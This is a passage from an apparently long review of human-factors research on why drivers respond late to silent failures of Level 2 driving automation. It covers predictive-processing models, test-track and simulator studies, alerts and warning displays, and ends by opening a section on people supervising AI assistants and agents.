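The researchers set the model's parameters by hand, using two scenarios. For a braking car ahead, they compared 896 simulations with published trends in human driving. The model's response times rose with the gap between the cars much as people's do, and it braked harder in more urgent situations. For an oncoming car that swerves into the driver's lane, they used a simulator study with 21 or 22 people in each of three versions. When the other car headed straight at them, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of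 runs. The model's typical response times were about right, but its steering times did not vary between versions the way people's did. When the other car only partly entered the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

Schumann and colleagues then tested the model, with the same parameter values, on a scenario they had not used for fitting, in which a car turns right on a red light into the driver's path. They report that the model also closely reproduced the human data, which came from the first responses of 52 people in a Canadian simulator study. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the first two scenarios, because the researchers could not adjust the parameters to match the new data.

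None of these drivers was using automation, though. Wei, McDonald and colleagues applied active inference directly to automation failures in 2022, in *Modeling Driver Responses to Automation Failures With Active Inference*. Safe-D's *Enhancing automated vehicle safety through testing with realistic driver models* describes a related project that then developed a model of ordinary car following. After training on real driving data, the model predicted drivers' control of the car significantly better than a standard rule-based model, and about as accurately as neural networks in three of four evaluations. Routine following includes few surprises, so these results don't show that the model can predict when drivers will respond to a failure.

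*Active Inference Models of AV Takeovers* (2025) bears more directly on the dispute between expectation and arousal. The researchers fitted an active inference model to drivers' takeovers from automated vehicles in a simulator, and it captured the takeover times accurately. They then tested how the model's parameters related to drivers' self-reported fatigue, trust and situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening around them).

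Drivers who were more fatigued were less certain whether they needed to take over, because they learned less about the state of the world from what they saw. This resembles a lower gain, since each observation changes the driver's beliefs less. Drivers with better situation awareness had more precise beliefs about their surroundings and how these would change. Drivers with more trust considered a wider range of conditions compatible with any given state.

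The result for trust fits poorly with the idea that trust is simply high precision, because a wider range means lower precision. But it could explain late responses, because a trusting driver who thinks almost any amount of looming is compatible with a working system will not be surprised by a little more. In related work with a similar model, trust correlated mainly with the parameters that set how fast perceptual evidence accumulates. Trust, which is a kind of expectation, may therefore lower the gain, in which case the two explanations describe one process. However, these are correlations with questionnaire answers and cannot show that trust or fatigue caused the differences.

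### Can the theory explain any result?

One worry about all these accounts is that researchers cannot observe what a driver expects. If a driver brakes late, they can say the driver expected the looming. If another driver brakes early in the same situation, they can say that driver expected trouble. A theory that lets researchers choose the expectation after seeing the result can fit any braking time, so it cannot predict when a driver will brake.

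The objection is fair for the example of the exiting truck, where the only evidence of what the driver expected is that the driver didn't brake. It is much weaker for the simulator study, because Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues calculated the expected looming from how the cruise control was designed to behave and took the gain from drives without cruise control. The model's prediction of the average delay could therefore have been wrong, but it was accurate.

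Researchers can also use traffic data to define expectations in advance. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues used a neural network trained on observed traffic to predict where other vehicles would go next. It assigned a probability to each possible position, so the researchers could calculate how surprising the actual movement was without asking what any driver had been thinking. They demonstrated this on two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly in the middle of a right turn.

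Dinparastdjadid and colleagues picked their two events because they were surprising, so the analysis is a demonstration rather than a test. They also had to choose how old a prediction should be when it is compared with what happened, and they used one second for some measures and two for others. With one measure, a shorter interval gave a smaller peak of surprise. These settings would have to be fixed before anyone compared the results with drivers' response times.

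Researchers can also build expectations into a model without counting them as parameters. The simulated driver of Schumann and colleagues assumes that other road users follow traffic rules, and the researchers wrote in the relevant rule for each scenario. When they moved to the junction scenario, they kept the same parameter values but made the driver expect the other car to give way, an expectation hardly anyone would dispute. It is much less obvious which expectation to write in for a silent failure, because one driver may expect the cruise control to stop for anything, while another who has read the manual may know its limits.

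Engström and colleagues also concede that if a driver expects no looming, predictive processing "does not really bring anything new to the table" about when the driver will brake. Most successful predictions of braking in manual driving, including those for when the car ahead brakes, are therefore not evidence that drivers respond to prediction errors, because a model that simply accumulated looming could make the same predictions.

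A real test therefore needs drivers who have learned to expect some looming. For adaptive cruise control, researchers could use the car's logs, which record how late and how hard the system braked each time, to calculate how much looming the driver expects. They could then publish the predicted response times before letting the system fail.

They would also need to check before the failure that drivers had learned the system's habits, for instance by having them press a button whenever the braking seemed overdue during normal events. Otherwise a defender of the theory could explain a failed prediction by saying the drivers had expected something else. The expected-looming model would be wrong if drivers used to late braking responded no later than the rest, even though all the drivers could tell when braking was overdue, watched the road and were equally alert.

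## Whether the fault lies in looking or in understanding

If drivers respond late to silent failures because they aren't looking, keeping their eyes on the road should solve the problem. But if they respond late because they wrongly expect the car to act, some drivers will still hit things in plain view even with their eyes on the road.

### Crashing with eyes on the object

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. Drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes before the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

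The 76 were the drivers in the second and third experiments. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed their responses in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Sixteen had read instructions and the other 60 had taken classroom training. All had learned that they must step in whenever needed, and the examples they were given included objects in the lane.

The car travelled at up to 70 km/h. The object first came into view over a crest, about 11 seconds before the car reached it. The lead car hid it about three seconds later, then swerved away and left it fully visible for the last 2.5 seconds. The automation did not brake or give a warning. All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds.

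Weak visual evidence can't explain these crashes. At 2.5 seconds before collision, looming (1/τ) was 0.4 per second, twice the level at which drivers in the recordings of real crashes and near-crashes typically braked. Yet 10 of the 21 drivers who crashed never started to steer, and none of them braked.

After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. The researchers classed 46 drivers as high-trust, 26 as low-trust and 4 as in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group. High-trust and low-trust drivers typically showed the first visible sign of noticing something, such as a change of expression, about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in the 0.8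 seconds between them.

So drivers who trusted the automation noticed something just as early as the others but acted later, as they would if they were waiting for the car to act. In a separate analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. But they said this after the event, and "I thought it would brake" is an obvious explanation for hitting a car they had been watching. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not proof that trust caused the crashes.

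### Other explanations for the crashes

Some drivers may have seen no need to avoid a garbage bag, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation, given the number of crashes in each group.

| | Hit the stationary car | Hit the garbage bag |
|---|---|---|
| Hands allowed off the wheel | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 |
| Hands required on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Overall, 27% of drivers hit the car and 28% hit the bag. Indifference may still explain a few of the bag collisions, because in the third experiment 5 of the 30 drivers who met the bag never steered, compared with 1 of the 30 who met the car.

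Trust in the experimenters is harder to rule out. The stationary car was a balloon dummy, the track had no other traffic, and a safety driver and a test leader sat in the back seat. A participant could reasonably have assumed that nobody would let them crash. That assumption would still be a wrong prediction, so it doesn't support the view that eyes on the road are enough. But it would make 28% a poor estimate of how often drivers would crash on a real road.

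Looking did matter earlier in the drive. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the 30 minutes before the event. Just before the crest, drivers who later crashed were looking at the road about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. The crest gave drivers about three seconds of preview, and those who missed it had less time to work out what the object was. Low attention may also have resulted from trust.

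Trust alone doesn't explain who crashed, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers were still predicting looming from moment to moment, while those who crashed were following the situation only in general terms. A driver who made no specific prediction about looming, not even that there would be none, would have no prediction error to respond to. This is possible, but nobody measured what these drivers predicted.

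### Hands on the wheel

Many Level 2 cars check that the driver is holding the wheel, but requiring this did not help drivers on the test track. In one experiment, drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel typically began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, and those who could take them off began 1.6 seconds before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across both experiments, 9 of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to.

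These groups are too small to show that holding the wheel has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 17 percentage points fewer crashes to 25 points more. The result may also be specific to obstacles, since a driver can't feel a stationary car ahead through the wheel but can feel the wheel turn the wrong way. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which having to hold the wheel after ignoring reminders to watch the road made drivers better at catching a silent drift out of the lane.

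### Looking equally early but responding later

None of the 76 drivers met the object while driving manually, so the test-track results don't show how much the automation delayed them. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) compared manual and automated driving in a simulator. The 48 participants drove through a town at 30 mph, twice manually and twice with a hands-off Level 2 system. The researchers told them that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard.

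Each drive included three real hazards and three similar events that never became hazards, such as a pedestrian who walked towards the road and stopped. Eye tracking showed no significant difference between manual and automated driving in how soon drivers first looked at the real hazards, but drivers braked or steered later with automation. The table gives the average time of the first manoeuvre relative to the moment the hazard became real, for example when a pedestrian started to cross.

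| Hazard | Manual driving | Hands-off Level 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

Drivers who look early do not always respond early. Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may have expected the system to respond despite what they had been told. That seems doubtful, because each driver went through 12 events with the automation on, and it reacted to none of them. A false belief that it would brake should have faded, but drivers did not start their manoeuvres significantly earlier as they gained experience.

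The instructions may be a simpler explanation, because they could make drivers respond late even if they looked in time and understood the system correctly. The researchers asked drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking or steering switched it off. Drivers therefore had a reason to wait until they were sure that a pedestrian would cross, especially as half of the events never became hazardous. They may also have lost time moving their hands back to the wheel. Lee and colleagues cite Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), who found that drivers reacted faster to a silent failure with their hands on the wheel.

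### Telling drivers what the system can do

If wrong predictions cause some of the delay, the easiest remedy is to correct them before the drive. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested this with 96 drivers in the United States. They modified a car so that its steering assistance could be set to high or low capability. One version of the training described the steering as highly capable and said it would handle most curves on the highway. The other warned that it might have difficulty with them. The researchers paired each version with each capability setting, so the training matched the car for some drivers and contradicted it for others.

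Participants drove for about 45 minutes on public roads and then made 12 runs on a test track at 40 mph. On some runs, the researchers asked them to text or watch a video. On the seventh run, each driver faced one of two surprise events without an alert. Either a safety driver secretly steered the car over the lane marking, or the vehicle ahead swerved away to reveal a much slower one.

Drivers whose training described the steering as highly capable had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, regardless of what the car could actually do. This was true both on public roads and just before the surprise event. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 9. The training had no significant effect on how long drivers took to resolve the surprise event.

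This second result is weak evidence that training can't speed up responses. The training was about steering, but one of the two events required braking, which the cruise control could handle on its own. Several drivers watched the slow vehicle without braking because they wanted to "see what the car would do", and the car slowed down, so in those cases the researchers were timing the cruise control.

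The Swedish test-track crashes are stronger evidence that instructions are not enough, since more than a quarter of the drivers crashed even though they had been told about objects in the lane. But every driver had some instruction, so nobody knows how many would have crashed without any.

Instructions may also lose their influence as drivers gain experience. Russell and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and Krems, who gave people a correct, an idealised or an overly negative description of adaptive cruise control. People's beliefs differed at first but became more accurate as they used the system. Experience helps only if drivers encounter the system's limits. In another study from the review, Itoh found that some drivers expected cruise control to brake for stationary cars, apparently because they had often seen it brake behind cars that were coming to a stop.

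### Letting drivers experience a failure

Drivers might learn more from a failure than from a description of one. After the surprise event in the American study, drivers spent 3.2 percentage points less time looking away from the road, and the odds that they kept their hands off the wheel most of the time fell by about half. They became more careful even though the researchers had told them no more surprises were planned. Their ratings of trust did not fall significantly, so the change would not have shown up in a questionnaire.

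Every driver had a surprise event, however, so there was no comparison group without one. Most of the change in looking came from the video task, where time looking away fell by 8 points. Some drivers may simply have lost interest in the videos.

*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger change in a desktop simulator. Students supervised an automated car while doing a visual memory task on a laptop. After about a minute, the car drove straight at a fallen tree, and a minute later at a stalled motorcycle. Of the 13 students with their hands off the wheel, 10 did not respond to the tree, but only 2 did not respond to the motorcycle. They improved even though they had about 2 seconds to respond to the motorcycle, compared with about 5 for the tree.

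Another 13 students kept a hand on the wheel, and only 2 of them failed to respond to the tree. They looked away from the road about as much as the hands-off group (74% and 76% of the time), so holding the wheel did not help by making them watch the road more. It may have reminded them that they were still responsible for driving. The test-track drivers were already watching the road and had no other task, which may be why holding the wheel made no visible difference to them.

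A lesson from one failure may not last. Cabrall and colleagues do not expect such learning on real roads, where hazards are much rarer. A simple rule for estimating a probability from experience, Laplace's rule of succession, shows why:

estimated chance of failure = (failures seen + 1) / (events seen + 2)

Suppose two drivers have each seen ten braking events, and for one of them the system failed once. That driver estimates the chance of another failure at 2/12, or 17%, and the other estimates the chance of a failure at 1/12, or 8%. If both then see 990 successful events, their estimates fall to about 0.2% and 0.1%, so both expect the system to work almost every time. The failure may have a longer effect if it leaves the driver able to imagine a crash, but none of these experiments followed drivers for long enough to find out.

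Practice failures can also mislead drivers. A driver who experiences one in every training session may conclude that the system is much less reliable than it is and stop using it. Practice would have to teach drivers what a failure looks like without making failures seem common.

### Showing the limits while driving

The continuous display that Engström and colleagues proposed on theoretical grounds could show, for example, how hard the cruise control is braking as a percentage of its maximum. A driver who saw it reach 80% behind a slowing lorry would learn, without the system having to fail, that it had little braking capacity left. Seppelt and Lee (2015), whose work Russell and colleagues review, reached a similar conclusion from modelling and simulation, and recommended feedback that drivers can take in without looking at it directly.

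Like an alert, a display can't warn of something the system has missed, so if the radar discards a stationary car as a road sign, the display will show a clear road. A display that highlighted every detected object would at least leave that car unmarked, but the driver would have to notice the missing mark within a few seconds. Displays can also confuse people. In a simulator study by Banks and Stanton, also in the American review, drivers relied on the display to tell whether they or the car was driving, but it left some of them unsure.

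The car's own behaviour can also provide feedback. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would steer more often and trust the system less if it kept to the lane less precisely. This resembles the gauge-monitoring experiment, in which people caught more of the faults the automation missed when its reliability varied. Less precise lane-keeping needs no display, but it deliberately makes the product worse. Nobody tested this on the track, so the right amount of imprecision is unknown.

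### Keeping the human as the driver

Victor and colleagues conclude that automation should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead. One way to make this clear is to have the person drive and the automation step in only when needed. *Adaptive automation* calls this backup automation and contrasts it with forced manual driving, in which the car drives until the driver is distracted and then makes the driver take over. Forced manual driving therefore returns control when the driver is least ready for it.

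Cabrall and colleagues tested backup automation with the same hazards, the tree and the motorcycle. An eye tracker detected when drivers had looked away for too long, and the car then took over. In one version, the car took over only if it was also about to leave the road or hit something. Drivers with a backup looked away from the road 54% of the time, about as much as those with no automation (53%) and less than those supervising automation (75%). Drivers with a backup apparently failed to notice or try to avoid a hazard in 3 of 102 encounters, compared with 16 of 52 for those supervising.

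The comparison is less clear than it looks from these numbers, because the researchers measured the two groups differently. For supervised automation, they checked steering and braking records, but for the backup, they relied on an experimenter's notes about whether the driver seemed to be trying. In five further collisions, nobody could tell whether the driver was trying.

Drivers with the backup hit the obstacles in 45 of the 102 encounters, while drivers with no automation never hit one. In 19 of the collisions, the driver was trying to swerve or brake but could not get control back from the car. Another 18 came from faults in how the system switched between the driver and the automation. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people stay more engaged when driving than when supervising, but this backup made the car more dangerous than it was without automation.

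Better engineering could remove many of those collisions. Having the system take control only when it both detected distraction and predicted a collision or road departure already cut the time under automated control from 56% to 17%, with no significant increase in time off the road. It is harder to tell whether drivers would start to rely on the backup. The researchers tried hiding it, reasoning that people can't rely on something they don't know exists, and found no significant difference in how much drivers looked away. But each drive lasted less than three minutes. An owner whose car has quietly corrected a dozen lapses over a year will probably notice, and may then feel freer to look at a phone.

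## How silent failures and alerted handovers differ

An alert lets a driver know that something is wrong without having to work it out from the view of the road. In a silent failure, the driver believes the automation is working, and the only sign that it isn't is that the road looks slightly odd. Alerts should therefore help drivers notice failures sooner, but a driver who has noticed a failure may still not be ready to drive.

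### What an alert changes

The less often an alert sounds falsely, the more it should change the driver's mind. The trusting driver in the accumulation example put the odds of a failure at 1 to 10,000 and needed nine samples of the road to think a failure more likely than not. If an alert sounds in 90% of failures and in one normal braking event in 100,000, a single alert multiplies those odds by 90,000, to 9 to 1. If it sounds in one normal event in 1,000 instead, it multiplies the odds by only 900, and the driver should put the chance of a failure at about 8%.

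A good alert also has only one meaning. When drivers see looming, they have to work out whether the system has failed, the system is braking late, or the car ahead is about to turn off. The reminders that kept the test-track drivers' eyes on the road didn't mean that the automation had failed, so a driver could obey every reminder and still expect the car to avoid the obstacle.

Researchers have stated some predictions about the two kinds of failure, and others follow from their theories. According to McDonald and colleagues, Seppelt and Lee's model compares the driver's understanding of the system with the system's actual state. It predicts that drivers will respond immediately to a takeover request when the two match, and will otherwise rely on cues such as time to collision.

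| Prediction | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| In a silent failure, drivers respond once looming differs from what they expect of the system | Stated by Engström and colleagues |
| After a takeover request, drivers who have stopped following the traffic need time to rebuild their predictions | Stated by Engström and colleagues |
| Drivers respond at once to a request that fits their understanding of the system | Stated by Seppelt and Lee |
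| An alert removes the delay that expected looming causes | Inferred from the prediction-error view |
| An alert helps most when the driver is looking elsewhere | Inferred from the view that expectancy governs looking |
| With an alert, the time drivers take to notice depends less on how abrupt the failure is | Inferred from the accumulation view |

If the inference from accumulation is right, alerts save attentive drivers the most time in gentle failures. In the silent steering failures, drivers took about 1.1 seconds to respond to a fault that allowed 2.2 seconds, and 4.2 seconds to one that allowed 7.1. An alert that made everyone respond after one second would save 0.1 seconds in the abrupt failure and 3.2 seconds in the gentle one, where drivers already had more time to spare. In abrupt failures, an alert would mainly help drivers who were looking at something else and might not have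 responded at all.

These predictions are about noticing, but a driver can notice a problem and still wait. In McDonald and colleagues' review of takeover experiments, takeover time increased roughly linearly with the time available. Most of that research didn't cover silent failures, so drivers who get an alert must also take longer when they can. This is sensible, since a driver with ten seconds can check the mirrors before changing lanes. Takeover time, the usual measure, therefore doesn't show how quickly an alert made the driver notice the problem.

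### The platooning experiment

McDonald and colleagues compared silent and alerted failures in their platooning experiment for the Safe-D project. The 64 participants, aged 19 to 65, had never driven a car with automation. In the simulator, a Level 2 system drove them at 65 mph in a line of three vehicles, one second behind the vehicle ahead.

Each driver completed four drives. After five miles, the vehicle ahead either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. In the critical versions, the vehicle ahead braked at 5 m/s² or the stalled car was 5 seconds away. In the non-critical versions, it braked at 2 m/s² or the stalled car was 10 seconds away. One group of drivers got a sound and a visual takeover request as soon as the event began, and the other got neither. Takeover time ended when the driver pressed the brake pedal by a tenth of its range or turned the wheel by two degrees.

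An alert could save more time in the non-critical failure, where the vehicle ahead braked more gently. With a one-second gap at 65 mph, looming (1/τ) reaches 0.2 per second about 1.1 seconds after the vehicle ahead starts to brake at 5 m/s², but takes about 2.4 seconds at 2 m/s². On the accumulation view, the silent group should therefore have lagged further behind the alerted group in the non-critical failure.

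The results do not clearly show that drivers respond differently to silent failures and alerted handovers. Drivers took over significantly sooner in critical scenarios, whether the vehicle ahead braked or a stalled car appeared. The median takeover time was longer with silent failures in every condition, but the effect of the alert was not statistically significant, and neither was its interaction with how critical the scenario was. The same was true of the shortest time to collision that drivers reached after taking over.

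Conditions in the experiment were unusually favorable for handling silent failures. The researchers told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused on the drive, and they describe the findings as a best case for this reason. Drivers who are already watching the road don't need an alert to draw their eyes back to it. Something also went wrong after five miles in every drive, so by the second drive people had reason to be ready. According to the team's own review, repeated exposure is one of the strongest influences on takeover time.

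The analysis could also have missed an effect for two reasons. If the groups were equal in size, each had 32 drivers. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers also excluded the 11 drives that ended in a crash. If silent failures caused most of those crashes, excluding them removed the worst responses from the silent group.

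A later analysis of the same experiment, Alambeigi and McDonald's (2023) *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, found that silent failures did lengthen takeover times, but on average by too little to matter in practice. Silent failures had larger effects on driving after the takeover. Drivers accelerated or braked harder and came closer to a collision, by amounts that Alambeigi and McDonald consider significant for safety. The presence of an alert still mattered less than how critical the scenario was.

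A small delay can greatly reduce safety because the time to collision falls quickly. In the critical braking scenario, it is about 3.1 seconds when the vehicle ahead has been braking for 1.5 seconds, and 1.9 seconds half a second later. A driver who responds half a second late has to brake much harder, so the average takeover time understates the benefit of an alert.

McDonald and colleagues also fitted an accumulation model to the braking times. The best fit had m = −0.3 per second, meaning that evidence other than looming was pushing drivers towards braking. Without any looming or noise, the accumulated evidence would reach the threshold after about 3.3 seconds. Both the alerts and the knowledge that something happened in every drive could have supplied some of this extra evidence, and a single fitted value can't separate the two.

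The experiment supports the prediction that alerts help, mainly through what drivers do after taking over. It does not really support the prediction that alerts make the timing less dependent on how abrupt the failure is. A fairer test would record when drivers first looked at the hazard or reached for the brake, and would use drivers who had other things to look at and experienced only one failure each.

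### Getting back into the loop

Drivers learn from an alert that they have to take over, but not how fast the gap is closing or what is in the next lane. Researchers describe a driver who lacks this sort of knowledge as "out of the loop", usually without defining the loop. Engström and colleagues, drawing on predictive processing, define drivers as in the loop for a task if they are continuously predicting the sensory input related to it and cancelling the prediction errors.

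On this definition, a driver can be in one loop and out of another. Engström and colleagues distinguish three levels of driving: moment-to-moment control of speed and steering, handling the current traffic situation, and choosing a route. A person driving manually usually makes predictions at all three levels. The driver of a Level 2 car may still predict how the gap to the car ahead will change, as an attentive passenger might. A driver who trusts the system more may follow only the general traffic situation, and one reading a newspaper makes predictions only about the route.

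When an alert sounds, such a driver can revise the top level of the generative model almost at once, from "the car is driving" to "I have to drive". The lower levels still have to produce new predictions about steering and distance, which requires the driver to look at the road for a while. Engström and colleagues suggest that this may explain why drivers take surprisingly long to resume control from Level 3 automation, citing 5 to 7 seconds from a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues.

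At 100 km/h, a car covers 139 to 194 metres in that time. It would hit the simulated van that braked at 3.5 m/s² about 6.3 seconds after the braking began, so even an alert at the start of braking would leave such a driver little more than a second, if any time at all.

Drivers usually first touch the controls sooner than the 5 to 7 seconds that Engström and colleagues think they need. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

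Drivers can act early without having regained full awareness or control. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes an experiment in which drivers detected 29% of hazards when they had 3 seconds to take over and 49% when they had 6 seconds. McDonald and colleagues cite research in which drivers took up to 40 seconds to return to normal control of the car. They also found that takeover requests make drivers respond sooner but lead to more rapid, small steering corrections. This is consistent with drivers grabbing the wheel before they can predict what the car will do.

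Handovers may also be slow simply because drivers have to put down a phone, find the pedals and get their hands to the wheel. The evidence in McDonald and colleagues' review suggests that this explains much of the delay before the first action. Drivers holding a device take longer to respond than drivers using a mounted one. A hands-free task adds little or nothing to takeover time compared with no task, even though it also takes attention away from the road.

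How drivers control the car after taking over fits the predictive account better. Free hands seem to be enough for a quick first response, but tasks that leave the hands free still make drivers worse at controlling the car afterwards. Drivers drift further from the centre of the lane, come closer to other vehicles and crash more often.

The steering in the platooning experiment is weak evidence of the same division. McDonald and colleagues modelled the first swerve as a preprogrammed movement that the driver starts and doesn't correct. This model accounted for 77% of the variation in steering, on average. Their model of the steering that followed, in which the driver continuously corrects the car's path, accounted for only 32%. Drivers need to predict constantly while steadying the car, but very little during a swerve they don't correct. The evidence is weak because the second model's poor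 fit may only mean that the model was poor.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving drivers a few seconds to prepare before a handover. Some would watch the road with their hands occupied, and others would hold the wheel with the road hidden. Those who watched the road should then steer better than the others if drivers mainly need to rebuild their predictions, and worse if drivers mainly need to get into position.

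### What a driver's own steering provides

Even a driver who watches the road throughout may have less information than one who is steering. Drivers who steer know which way they have just turned the wheel, so they can predict how the view will change. When automation steers, drivers have to work this out from the view itself.

In *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of this in people's gaze. Twelve people travelled round a simple oval track in a simulator at 8 m/s. Sometimes they steered. At other times they kept their hands on the wheel, ready to take over, while the car followed either a recording of their own earlier steering or a recording that was the same for everyone. The replays of their own steering showed them the same view they had seen when driving, so any change in gaze had to come from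 not being in control.

The change was small. Drivers typically looked at a point they would reach in 2.00 seconds when they were steering, 2.17 seconds when they watched their own steering and 2.22 seconds when they watched the standard recording. At that speed, the difference was less than two metres. In every condition, their eyes followed a point on the road for about a third of a second, slightly less when the car was steering, and then jumped to one further on.

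Mole and colleagues suggest that automation makes drivers less certain of the car's path by removing the predictive signal they get from steering. Drivers could compensate by looking further ahead and moving their gaze to new points sooner. If so, the standard recording should have had the largest effect, because drivers couldn't predict it from their own habits. They did look furthest ahead with that recording, but the difference from replays of their own steering was close to zero.

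The researchers did not test this hypothesis. The same results could arise because looking closer to the car while steering helps drivers control it. Under either explanation, the experiment suggests a limit to what eye-tracking cameras can detect. Mole and colleagues propose that unusual gaze could reveal a driver who has stopped monitoring. But drivers in this experiment looked at nearly the same places whether or not they were steering, so normal gaze wouldn't prove that a supervising driver can predict the car's movements as well as someone driving it.

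### When silence becomes evidence

Good alerts have a cost, because drivers learn something when they don't hear one. Suppose the chance of a failure in some period is 1 in 1,000, and alerts catch 90% of failures without any false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system has failed when there has been no alert is

0.001 × 0.1 / (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999) ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. The driver is right to be more relaxed, and has less reason to watch for the failures that remain.

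In the earlier calculation about glances, which assumed one silent failure per 1,000 hours, looking every four seconds was worthwhile if a missed failure did at least £5,000 of harm on average. If alerts catch nine in ten failures, this threshold rises to £50,000. With an average harm of £10,000, the driver's best policy then changes from looking every four seconds to never looking.

Alerts can still make driving safer overall. Suppose drivers without alerts would miss 100 of 1,000 failures. If alerts covered 900 of those failures and drivers dealt with 98% of the alerted ones, they would miss 18. They would then have to miss more than 82 of the 100 silent failures for alerts to increase the total missed. Drivers might well miss that many if they had stopped watching, but probably not if they only watched less.

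Silence is also less reassuring in some situations than in others. The 90% is an average, and the failures without alerts tend to be the ones the system can't detect. A cruise control that ignores stationary vehicles at high speed, and doesn't warn of them either, might catch none of the failures in that situation. The lack of an alert then doesn't make a failure any less likely. A driver who doesn't know this will relax there too, because silence is usually reassuring.

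The way manufacturers describe alerts could make this worse. McDonald and colleagues told all their participants that the automation would ask them to intervene if it reached a limit, and everyone practised responding to that request. Someone who took this literally would assume that, without a request, the automation had not reached a limit. This assumption may have slowed the silent group a little, although the instruction to stay focused would have countered the effect.

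Drivers seem to judge automation by its warnings. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 50 people who supervised a simulated Level 3 car that began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. Each person did four drives of about five minutes, two in light traffic and two in heavy traffic. When the time to collision fell below five seconds, a message told them to brake in one drive of each pair but not in the other. People trusted automation less after the session than before it. During the session, whether they were warned affected their trust more than the traffic did. These trust ratings don't show how quickly people took over.

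A false alarm or a silent failure can make drivers watch more. In an experiment described in the 2024 road safety report from DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, drivers spent about 35% of their time looking at the traffic and the car's controls and instruments. This rose to about 44% after a false alarm and to 54% after a later silent error. The silent error always came second in this account, so some of the second rise could be a delayed effect of the false alarm. The account also covers ten-minute periods, too short to show whether the extra watching would last through months of uneventful driving.

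### Graded warnings and uncertainty displays

A graded warning system can reduce the harm from silent failures. It sounds a full alarm when a failure is nearly certain and gives the driver a milder warning when a failure is only more likely than usual. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of a million events are failures.

| Signal | Failures | Normal events | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
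| Alarm | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| Mild warning | 350 | 9,990 | 3.4% |
| Silence | 50 | 988,910 | 1 in 20,000 |

An alarm here justifies braking, and a mild warning justifies looking at the road. A single alarm that caught the same 950 failures would be false about 91% of the time, so drivers would have to either brake unnecessarily most times it sounded or distrust it. The mild warning would also prompt drivers to look about once every hundred events, giving them some regular practice at monitoring traffic.

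Graded warnings don't remove the problem, though. Silence in this example is even more reassuring than before, because the system now catches 95% of failures. A driver who looks up after a mild warning will find nothing wrong 29 times out of 30. The drivers in DEKRA's account watched more after one false alarm, but they might stop looking up after a few hundred false alarms.

An uncertainty display goes further by continuously showing the system's confidence, for example in how clearly it detects the lane markings. This could help most with false certainty, as in the earlier example of steering on snow. Suppose the system fails in 1 in 10,000 bends on dry roads and 1 in 100 on snow, and 1% of the bends are snowy. The average failure rate is about 1 in 5,000. A driver who knows only the average expects twice the actual failure rate on dry roads and one-fiftieth of it on snow. A display that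 distinguished the two conditions would let the driver relax on dry roads and watch closely on snow.

Such a display helps only if the system's confidence estimate drops when failure is more likely. If the estimate stays high while the system follows the wrong marking, the display will increase the driver's trust just when the driver needs to intervene.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Liu and He (2026) tested a head-up display, which overlays information on the driver's view of the road, with 48 people in a driving simulator. The display was meant to help drivers anticipate how a situation would develop when the automation missed a hazard without warning. Their analysis suggests that such displays improve takeovers by improving drivers' situation awareness. If so, designers should judge an uncertainty display by whether drivers who use it can say what is about to happen on the road, rather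 than whether they know how confident the system is.

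## What the accounts imply for supervising AI assistants and agents

A person who reads an AI assistant's answer or approves code written by an AI agent is supervising automation that is usually right, as a driver using cruise control does. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.) The driving theories only partly apply to this person, because researchers built them around situations in which an object ahead grows larger in the driver's view and a crash is seconds away.

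### What carries over from driving

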